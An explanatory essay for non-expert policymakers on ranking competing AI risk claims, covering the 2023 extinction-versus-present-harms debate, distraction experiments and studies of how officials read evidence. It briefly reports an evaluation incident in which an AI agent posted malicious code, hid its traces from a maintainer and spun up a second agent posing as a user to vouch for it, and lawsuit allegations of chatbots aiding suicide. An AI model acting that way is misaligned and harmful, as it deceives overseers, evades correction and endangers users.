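# How Non-Expert Decision-Makers Can Weigh Competing Claims About Which AI Risk Is Most Urgent

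## The position of a decision-maker who is not an expert

Legislators, regulators and charitable foundations have to decide which risks of artificial intelligence (AI) to deal with first. Few of the people who make these decisions have worked in the field. Scientists, company heads, lawyers and campaigners warn them about the risks, often ranking one above the others. A non-expert decision-maker is someone who must prioritize the risks without being able to settle the technical dispute about them.

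A decision-maker who is not an expert has limited attention to distribute, meaning staff time, hearings, money and political effort. An advocate is a person or body that asks a decision-maker to give a risk more or less attention. The term applies regardless of honesty or competence, and covers a Nobel laureate giving a lecture as well as a company's lobbyist. A claim of urgency is narrower than a warning that a risk is serious, because it is a claim that the risk should get attention now, ahead of others.

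### What different decision-makers have to give

A member of a legislative committee has a limited number of hearing dates, a small staff, and enough political capital to push a few bills in a session. In the United States, demands on these resources grew during the autumn of 2026. In mid-September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described an industry urgently warning of harm and a Congress in no hurry to act. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that a law might include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build the next one. Any one of these proposals could fill a committee's calendar. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal.

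State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, face different limits. They can use existing statutes against unfair and deceptive trade practices, and Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, saw a new willingness among them to move quickly against AI developers. But they are short of lawyers and time for litigation. Eight of them used the same counsel when they sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports large identical passages in the complaints, which presumably saved each office considerable work. The law they use also influences which risks they pursue. A deception case depends on what a company told its customers, so it suits harms that have already reached those customers better than future harms.

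A foundation officer can spend money without a legislature's vote. In January 2026, the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) announced a US$700,000 gift from the Good Ventures foundation for Geoffrey Hinton's AI safety work. Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, left industry in 2023 to warn the public about AI. The US$700,000 could have gone instead to a group like Tech Justice Law, which had brought a dozen private suits against OpenAI before October and added four more that month. Such grants also change what other decision-makers hear, since they pay for advocates whom a committee may later call as witnesses.

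### The competing claims in late 2026

Loss of control is the risk that AI systems act against the wishes of the people who built them and nobody can stop or correct them. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the training of models on people's ratings of their answers, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and of meaningful risks within six to twelve months (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The evidence offered was an incident from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid traces of what it had done and set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request.

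Misuse means that someone uses a working AI system to cause harm, for example to break into computers or build a weapon. In September, Amodei (2026) listed cyberattacks and bioterrorism in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, alongside loss of control and "serious economic disruption", and concluded that companies must make models more capable at a slower pace. In November, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can misuse a system in these ways depends on the safeguards its developers install and test. Anthropic gave an example the same day. Its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

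Advocates for action on the harms AI already causes can point to named victims. The eight attorneys general accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not, above all for children. Their examples include a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it. They also object to the collection of children's data. The headline of Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes their description of all this as "Willful, Dangerous, Reckless, and Unlawful Conduct". Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general also sued in November, calling the company a public nuisance.

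Job loss more often appears in a list of risks than as a separate claim. Amodei's essay mentions it in three words. Hinton, in a talk that Worth covered, listed it between propaganda and loss of control, and stressed that this wave of automation threatens knowledge work as well as factory jobs. El Louadi (2025) ranks it higher in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper from the University of Tunis dated 30 November 2025. The paper sorts risks by the evidence for them and classes labour displacement (with a figure of more than 300 million jobs at risk), bias and the concentration of power as "observable". El Louadi wants governments to focus on these risks instead of speculation about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. A ranking like this ages quickly because the evidence changes. El Louadi listed "autonomous strategic awareness" in an AI system among the things nobody had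 observed by that date, and the incident Christiano described a year later makes that harder to maintain, though the agent involved was not a superintelligence.

The claim about concentration of power is that a few companies, and the people who run them, are gaining more control over society than anyone should have. Karpf (2026) made a sharp version of this claim in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He advised taking Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

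David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, asks decision-makers to give most of these warnings less weight. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in September in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which makers pay for the damage their products do, to discipline companies than have officials approve models in advance. Sacks called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture" because large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, while the makers of small custom models for business could not. Safety advocates answer that small models which anyone can download and alter pose their own dangers. Amodei shares the broader worry that delay would mean more deaths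 and less growth. He expects AI to be capable of curing most major diseases within five to ten years, but still wants to slow down.

A decision-maker will have trouble sorting these people into camps. The attorneys general sue over harm to children, but their complaints also mention "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa devotes a separate count to OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Amodei proposes one remedy, a slower pace, for three risks. Karpf distrusts Amodei but accepts much of the diagnosis.

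### How the claims became rivals

Researchers had studied unfair algorithms and runaway machines for years before the two subjects began to compete for headlines in the spring of 2023. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter to call for a temporary halt to AI development, and Hinton's public warnings followed. On 15 May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to today's problems.

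The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers on that scale. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not. The signatories did not claim that extinction risk was more urgent than AI's present harms. They compared it with pandemics and war, and the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the damage that AI was already doing.

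Critics nevertheless read the sentence as a claim that extinction risk should come first, and the words "global priority" gave them some reason to. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote that "other AI risks are as important, and are much more urgent." They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them should shut down their data centres at once. Since the companies were not doing so, most signatories presumably thought that runaway AI still needed a scientific advance nobody could foresee. In that case, they concluded, the harms already under way should come first, because governments could reduce them without waiting for such an advance. They added that the rules the industry proposed would strengthen the companies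 that proposed them.

In June the journal *Nature* took the same side in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes one of its demands, that the coming UK summit on AI must invite researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most exposed to them. The editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected in July that this assumed people could not worry about two things at once. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also wanted public discussion of both present harms and existential risks.

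This answer is fair when applied to worry or conversation, and researchers have since tested by experiment whether one warning distracts people from another. It is weaker when applied to attention, because a committee that gives its only free morning in March to chatbots and teenagers cannot give the same morning to biological weapons, even if its members care about both.

The argument from timing has also weakened somewhat since 2023. Lazar and colleagues could assume that their opponents thought the danger was some way off, but that assumption is incompatible with Christiano's figure of three years. VandeHei and Allen also report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic now want to stop training new models entirely, which is close to what Lazar and colleagues said people who really believed in the danger would have to do. These developments don't prove the believers right, but they do mean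 that a decision-maker can no longer rank the claims simply by which harm comes sooner, because advocates of several of them now place the harm within this term of office.

### Why the choice is hard

A non-expert can judge the arguments directly, but only in part. *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), recommends that readers look at both sides and judge for themselves. A committee's staff can establish that the incident with the second agent took place, and can notice when a speaker contradicts an earlier statement. They cannot readily work out whether that incident makes a takeover within three years likely or merely shows a bug that engineers will fix, and the argument depends almost entirely on that inference.

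An official also cannot simply adopt someone else's conclusion. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a policymaker who acts on a forecast, unlike a horse-racing tipster, must be able to explain it to the public, especially when the policy imposes large and uneven burdens. The essay's example is a restriction on the open release of AI models, which would make people and companies give up something they value because of a speculative future risk.

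Trusting the advocates might make up for a lack of expertise if they had nothing to gain, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for regulation, and there are similar doubts about most of the others. Such doubts are easy to abuse. Price and Connelly warn that people whose interests are threatened by a warning have a motive to discredit whoever gives it, so a decision-maker will hear attacks on character from all sides and should ignore them unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

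Deferring to the experts also fails, because they disagree about fundamentals. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for the work that set off the present wave of AI. Hinton and Bengio warn of superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differ by orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky and Soares see the disagreement as the mark of an immature field, which they find alarming because the field builds stronger machines every year. The essay on probabilities treats the spread of estimates as a sign that forecasters are guessing, and therefore as a reason to keep their numbers out of policy. Both readings fit the facts, so they do little to help the official decide.

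Price and Connelly compare the situation with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. On the eve of the launch, they argued for hours that the cold made it too dangerous, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had set a target of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Still, this case was easier than AI. Everyone knew that the engineers who had designed the seals were the experts, and an institution had the authority to act on their advice. Price and Connelly wrote in 2023 that AI had no such institution. By December 2026, the American companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, and Congress had not passed a law.

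## How the public and officials respond to competing warnings

Critics who called the extinction warning a distraction in 2023 were claiming that hearing more about extinction would lead people to do less about present harms. This could be true of newspaper readers but not of legislatures, or the other way round. Readers are easier to test because researchers can show them headlines and ask what worries them.

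### What headlines do to worry

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they recorded them in advance so that they could not pick out convenient results later. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's current dangers to society, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

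Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In Study 2, Hoes and Gilardi also asked how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, after realising that "capability" probably mixed the two together. The table shows by how many points the existential headlines raised or lowered the ratings. The adjusted P is the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least this large, corrected for the many hypotheses in each study. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

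| Rating | Study and scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
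| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which misses the usual threshold for statistical significance by 0.001. Such a narrow miss doesn't justify ignoring the fall, but there is a better reason to discount it. Study 3 found no fall, and it had more participants, each of whom rated every statement about present harms instead of one picked at random. A small effect in either direction is still possible.

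Whichever headlines they had read, participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, this is strange, since existential harm means the end of humanity. Perhaps the ten-point scale left too little room at the top to rate existential harms higher.

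The experiments leave much of the critics' argument untested. Each participant saw one set of headlines in one sitting, whereas real campaigns last for years. The participants were members of the public, and they could rate both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten without taking time or money from either. Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislative calendars or budgets, where time or money spent on one risk is unavailable for the other.

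### The distraction argument in steps

The critics also had a more detailed story about how the distraction works, which runs through companies and politicians more than through readers' feelings. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
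2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so an opponent has to reject one of them.

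Swoboda and colleagues mostly dispute the first premise. They ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, but they usually are in debates about their own industries, and tobacco and energy companies used that position to play risks down. On the third effect, Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies preferred to talk about the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, Google's chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. Among politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed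 one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

The reply about companies has held up least well. It is hard to say that companies do not steer discussion towards future risks when the head of Anthropic has spent the autumn of 2026 campaigning for laws against bioterrorism and loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that the tactic would be foolish for a company that wanted to avoid regulation, because frightened policymakers regulate more. That seems right, but it does not address the suspicion that a large company might want regulation.

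They treat the second premise more briefly, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum and that concern about extinction may lead people to look at other dangers of AI. They note that interest in AI ethics, judging by Google searches, held steady or grew in the months after the warnings of spring 2023, and that AI ethics organisations still received grants. Their figures stop late that year, too early to show a slower shift. They concede that there could be some distraction because the remedies differ. Cleaning bias out of training data, for example, helps with discrimination but may do nothing about extinction. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so a reader may want to check the examples. The examples are accurate, but they don't show whether warnings about extinction reduced attention to present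 harms. A signed bill on deepfakes shows that present harms got some attention in California's legislature, but nobody knows how much they would have got if legislators had never heard of extinction risk. Critics assert that present harms would have got more attention, but they haven't shown it either.

### Why places on an agenda are scarce

Political scientists have studied the scarcity of official attention for half a century, mostly through older issues such as pollution and health care. In a 1972 essay on ecology, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". The public discovers a problem with alarm and expects a quick solution, then learns what the solution would cost and loses interest, often because another problem has arisen. On this account, one warning can displace another even if nobody changes their mind about either.

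John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why the timing looks arbitrary. Kingdon found that recognised problems, worked-out proposals and political moods develop largely independently. A subject moves up for decision when all three come together, and these "policy windows" soon close. An advocate who has a draft bill ready may therefore win action on a lesser problem, while someone with a more serious problem but no bill will probably miss the chance.

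Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that a government can work on hundreds of subjects at once, because it hands them to separate committees and agencies, but its leaders can take up only a few at a time. Most subjects therefore get too little attention for years, until one suddenly gets a great deal. So whether two AI risks compete for attention depends on whether the same people have to handle both. A bill on chatbots and children might go to a consumer protection committee while a bill on biological weapons goes to one on public safety, and the two would not compete until both needed time on the floor.

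AI bills have so far been easy to spread across policy areas in this way. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff study AI legislation that American states passed between 2019 and 2022 and describe what they call "subsystem shopping". AI had no established policy area of its own, so advocates could attach a bill to an existing one, such as insurance or criminal justice, and choose the area with the most favorable politics. This gets harder as AI becomes a subject in its own right. If a legislature sets up an AI committee, bills on different AI risks all compete for its time, which may be a good reason for advocates of a neglected risk to avoid the committee.

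Bill counts give a rough check on the distraction claim. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a rise from 88 AI-related bills in Congress in 2022 to 181 in 2023, the year of the extinction statement. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023 and enacted 14. In 2025, according to *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026), the states considered more than 1,000 and enacted about 100. Most of the effort went to practical matters, such as state agencies' own use of AI and protecting consumers and children. The 2026 sessions were busier still, and *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan) lists worst-case catastrophes among the themes, along with children's mental health and automated decisions.

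These figures don't fit well with the idea that fear of extinction pushed present harms off the agenda. The number of bills grew several times over, and most of the effort still went to present harms. But a bill is easy to introduce. Only about one in ten of the 2025 bills became law, and one subject can push out another at that stage, when bills need votes and floor time.

A count by type of risk would be more useful than a total. The AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on how fully each covers 24 kinds of AI risk, as *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes. A document needs several clear and specific sentences about a risk to count as covering it well. Comparing these scores year by year could show whether coverage of one risk grew as coverage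 of another shrank, although text in a document is only a stand-in for the hours and money that officials spend.

CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators take cues from both local constituents and national politicians when they set their agendas, but that politically engaged partisans in their own state influence them more strongly. Advocates may therefore find it easier to get a risk onto the agenda if it greatly worries a small group of committed voters than if it slightly worries most voters.

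### What officials believe about AI

Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships about the effects they expected AI to have between 2025 and 2050. They asked the same questions of 524 officials in 2022, about six months before ChatGPT was released, and of 504 in 2023, about six months after. Large majorities expected more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%), and smaller majorities expected a higher probability of war between great powers (56%) and a weaker American democracy (53%). In their communities, 48% expected job losses and 17% expected job gains. Many took no position on some questions, such as bias and discrimination, where 21% answered "I don't know" and another 28% chose the neutral option.

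More than half of respondents (54%) said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make any in the next few years.

Between the two waves, support for government regulation of AI rose significantly and became the majority view among Republicans, but expectations about AI's effects did not change measurably. Officials had apparently become keener to act without becoming more worried, which is what Kingdon would predict if the release of ChatGPT opened a policy window. Hatz and colleagues are cautious about attributing the change to ChatGPT, because other things happened in those twelve months and the two waves used different samples of officials.

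Surveys of state legislators are smaller. Jacobson and colleagues wrote to 7,355 of them in December 2021 and heard from 129 offices, about 2%. In March 2026, a regular poll of the 132-member Ohio General Assembly drew 40 replies to its questions on AI. Most of those who answered already used AI in their legislative work and thought it made them more efficient. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) nevertheless found confusion about how to regulate AI and who should do so.

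Because so few legislators answer surveys, it helps to observe how they respond to email. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received expert information, some a story, and a control group only background on the organisation. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Ethical and economic framings worked equally well, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that this was true regardless of party.

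The result suggests that an advocate with one good story gets about as much attention as an advocate with research findings, although engaging with an email is very different from voting. This favours risks that have produced a victim or a memorable incident. Examples include the bereaved families in the lawsuits against OpenAI and the agent that set up a second account to vouch for it. It is harder to tell a story about job losses spread over thousands of offices, and harder still to tell one about a weapon that nobody has built yet.

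### How officials read evidence

Officials do care about evidence. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and report in *How Research Affects Policy* that mayors and other local officials would pay their own money to learn the results of impact evaluations, which are studies of whether a programme works. The officials then changed their beliefs in response to the results. But officials make errors in how they change their beliefs, and four groups of researchers have each found a different one. None of these experiments was about AI, so applying them to AI risk takes some judgement.

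#### Seeing what one already believes

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave 954 Danish city councillors a small table comparing two suppliers of a public service and asked which performed better. In one version, one school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and another had 47 satisfied and 9 dissatisfied. The second school performed better, with 84% of its parents satisfied against 77% at the first, but councillors had to work out the proportions to see this. When the researchers labelled the suppliers only A and B, between 73% and 77% of councillors answered correctly.

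Other councillors saw similar figures with the suppliers labelled "public" and "private", a choice that has long divided Danish politics. When the right answer suited their views on that issue, 84% to 98% found it, compared with 38% to 61% of those at the opposite extreme of opinion. The researchers expected more evidence to help, so in another experiment they gave some councillors one row of figures and others three or five. Prior attitudes affected answers more with five rows than with one, although the difference was statistically significant only when the private supplier was better. A sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes made broadly similar mistakes.

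The error is motivated reasoning, in which people examine evidence more critically when they dislike what it implies. An official who distrusts technology companies and one who distrusts regulators would probably misread the same report on AI in opposite directions, and a longer report may not help. Officials may still read evidence on AI risk more fairly now than they will once each party has a position to defend. Danish councillors had argued about public services for years, whereas Jacobson and colleagues found that AI policy in the American states began with broad support from both parties and only later split along party lines. Hatz and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans agreed more about what AI would do than about what government should do about it.

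#### Ignoring how uncertain a result is

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 policymakers, aid officials and researchers, mostly at development bank workshops and headquarters. Each person estimated how much a school programme would raise enrolment by assigning probabilities to the possible answers. They then saw results from two hypothetical studies and answered again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the person had expected, and whether they were shown with a narrow margin of error, a wide one or none.

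The experiment compares people with a rule from probability theory known as Bayesian updating:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate), where k = v² / (v² + s²)

Here v² measures how uncertain the person was beforehand, and s² how uncertain the study is. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 percentage points and a study finds 4. If v² and s² are equal, k is one half and the new estimate is 3. If s² is four times v², k is one fifth and the new estimate is only 2.4. The participants' estimates depended much less on the margin of error than they should under this rule, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. Participants also changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad news. A person with both biases could expect an effect almost 10% larger than the one the rule gives, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow.

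Policymakers, aid officials and researchers showed these biases to about the same degree. But the policymakers started out expecting larger effects than the researchers did, and they were more confident in their expectations even though they knew less about the programmes.

Variance neglect is a serious problem for anyone reading about AI risk, because the estimates are so uncertain. An official who hears that experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% may treat the figure much like a 5% chance of flooding that engineers have calculated from a century of records. The preference for good news is harder to apply to AI risk, because the experiment covered only the benefits of programmes. It might make officials too quick to accept reassurance about a risk, or too quick to believe that a proposed law will work. One immediately useful finding is that participants took better account of precision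 when they saw a study's sample size than when they saw the equivalent margin of error.

#### Mistaking a large effect for a well-proven one

In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) asked 1,713 American local government employees to choose between pairs of hypothetical programmes. Only 2.5% of them held elected office, and only 0.7% of the people invited took part. Each programme came with a table of up to 15 facts, which the researchers varied at random to isolate each fact's effect on the choice.

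Respondents were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. The quality of the evidence hardly mattered. Support was 2.2 points higher when the evidence came from a randomised experiment, the strongest method offered, than when it came from a focus group, a difference that could be due to chance. A sample of 5,000 people instead of 20 added 3.2 points. Politics had a larger effect than either, with support 8.9 points higher when the politics were favourable than when they were unfavourable. Support was also more than 10 points higher when a large effect was written as a percentage change than when the same kind of effect was written in percentage points.

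Respondents also rated studies as more reliable when they reported larger effects, though nothing else about the studies had changed. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. If it applies to harms as it does to benefits, the claims with the highest stakes will seem better supported than they are. Extinction is the extreme case, but people could also overrate the evidence for a figure such as 300 million jobs at risk.

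#### Losing track of scale

In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) found a weakness that at first seems to contradict this. They asked federal employees for the highest price at which they would fund each of six hypothetical programmes. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether they changed the final outcome or only a step towards it. The sample was 192 people from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

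Toma and Bell measured the elasticity of these valuations, which is the percentage by which the price rises when the impact rises by 1%. An official who valued every person helped equally would have an elasticity of 1. The federal employees' elasticity was 0.33, which means they would pay only about twice as much for a programme that does ten times as much good. Members of the public were even less sensitive to impact, with an elasticity of 0.21.

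The two experiments are more compatible than they seem. Spohn and colleagues showed two programmes side by side and described one effect as large, which anybody can notice. Toma and Bell's employees had to convert a number of people and a number of years into a price, usually while looking at only one programme, and most had no clear idea how. An official comparing AI risks could give a frightening claim too much credit and also fail to distinguish harm to ten thousand people from harm to ten million.

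Some of the insensitivity may be deliberate, since officials can value a programme for reasons that don't depend on how many people it helps. But Toma and Bell reduced it with two simple aids. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, to about 0.59, at which officials value a programme with ten times the impact almost four times as much. Adding a line with the yearly cost per person affected raised it by 0.20, although officials could have worked out that cost from the figures already on the page. In a separate experiment on 500 members of the public, the two aids together worked about twice as well as either alone.

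## Restating each claim so that it can be compared

Toma and Bell's federal employees valued programmes more sensibly when they could see the yearly cost per person. Nobody can work out such a figure from the statement "this is the most urgent AI risk", because it leaves out nearly everything the calculation needs. An official can ask the advocate for the rest:

1. What harm do you expect?
2. How large does the harm have to be to count?
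3. By when do you expect it?
4. What are you assuming?
5. How much of the harm would extra attention prevent?

Christiano's warning of a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years includes a specific harm and a time frame. But "high" could mean 10% or 60%, and a legislator also needs to know how much a law could reduce the risk. The attorneys general can describe harm to particular people, but a legislator would have to ask how many users are harmed and how many of them a new law would protect.

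### What harm, how large and by when

Even the word "risk" is ambiguous. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists four meanings: an unwanted event, the cause of the event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and each error costs $500,000 in legal claims, the risk in the last sense is $5,000 per consultation. Two witnesses may disagree about which risk is "greater" because one means more likely and the other means more severe.

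"Catastrophic" is even more ambiguous. California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, has the lowest threshold, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses when they surveyed 272 experts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, which is 100 million times California's figure. An advocate who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and an opponent who puts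 it at 1% may therefore expect the same events and differ only in what they call a catastrophe.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers, so it isn't defined by a particular number of deaths. A disaster that killed 5 billion people would leave more than 3 billion alive, and if their descendants rebuilt civilisation, it would not count as an existential catastrophe.

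A threshold can also exclude whole kinds of harm. SB 53 counts only damage from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. It would not count job losses at any scale, or ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each, even though the frauds would cost $2 billion in total.

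Time periods need the same care, because advocates often give officials who plan a few years ahead a probability for a whole century. Shulman and Thornley start from a 17% chance of global catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war in the next hundred years. If the chance is the same in every decade, that is about 1.85% per decade. But they admit that it may not be, since the most dangerous period for AI and pandemics could be more than ten years away. Christiano would presumably put much more of the AI risk in the first decade.

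### Whether the evidence matches the claim

Advocates often have good evidence for a narrower claim than the one they are making. *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), gives policymakers a way to check what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

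Salaudeen and colleagues try this on three claims that someone might base on a high score on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Even experts with PhDs answer only 65% of the questions correctly, and AI developers have cited high scores as proof of graduate-level reasoning.

| Claim about the model | Does a high GPQA score support it? | What further evidence would help |
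|---|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | Mostly | Guidance on how to interpret the score |
| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Only partly | Questions from fields such as medicine and engineering, and questions without multiple-choice answers |
| It can reason in general | Largely not | Tests of other reasoning, such as logic puzzles, and comparison with established reasoning tests |

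Decision-makers can check whether a test matches a claim by asking whether it covers all the relevant cases, agrees with an established standard, and measures the ability itself rather than skill at taking tests. They can also ask whether the result would hold in other settings and what would happen if people relied on it. A claim that fails these checks may still be true. For example, a GPQA score doesn't show that current models reason at graduate level, but they may well do so, and other evidence may show it.

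Salaudeen and colleagues write that their method also suits claims about risk, although they demonstrate it only on capabilities. It works quite well on Christiano's example of the agent that set up a second agent to vouch for it. The incident supports the claim that AI agents can do this during a safety evaluation. A takeover within three years would require agents to do it outside evaluations, and skilfully enough to defeat people trying to stop them. The method also applies to the lawsuits against OpenAI. A complaint about one suicide can establish what a chatbot told one person, if the court accepts the evidence, but a legislator needs other data to learn how common such cases are.

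### What effort is worth

Once an official has answers to the five questions, they fit into a formula:

value of effort = probability × size of harm × share of the harm that the effort averts

The result is the harm that the effort would prevent on average. Shulman and Thornley do this kind of calculation for the United States government. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost at most $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of their estimate of 1.85%.

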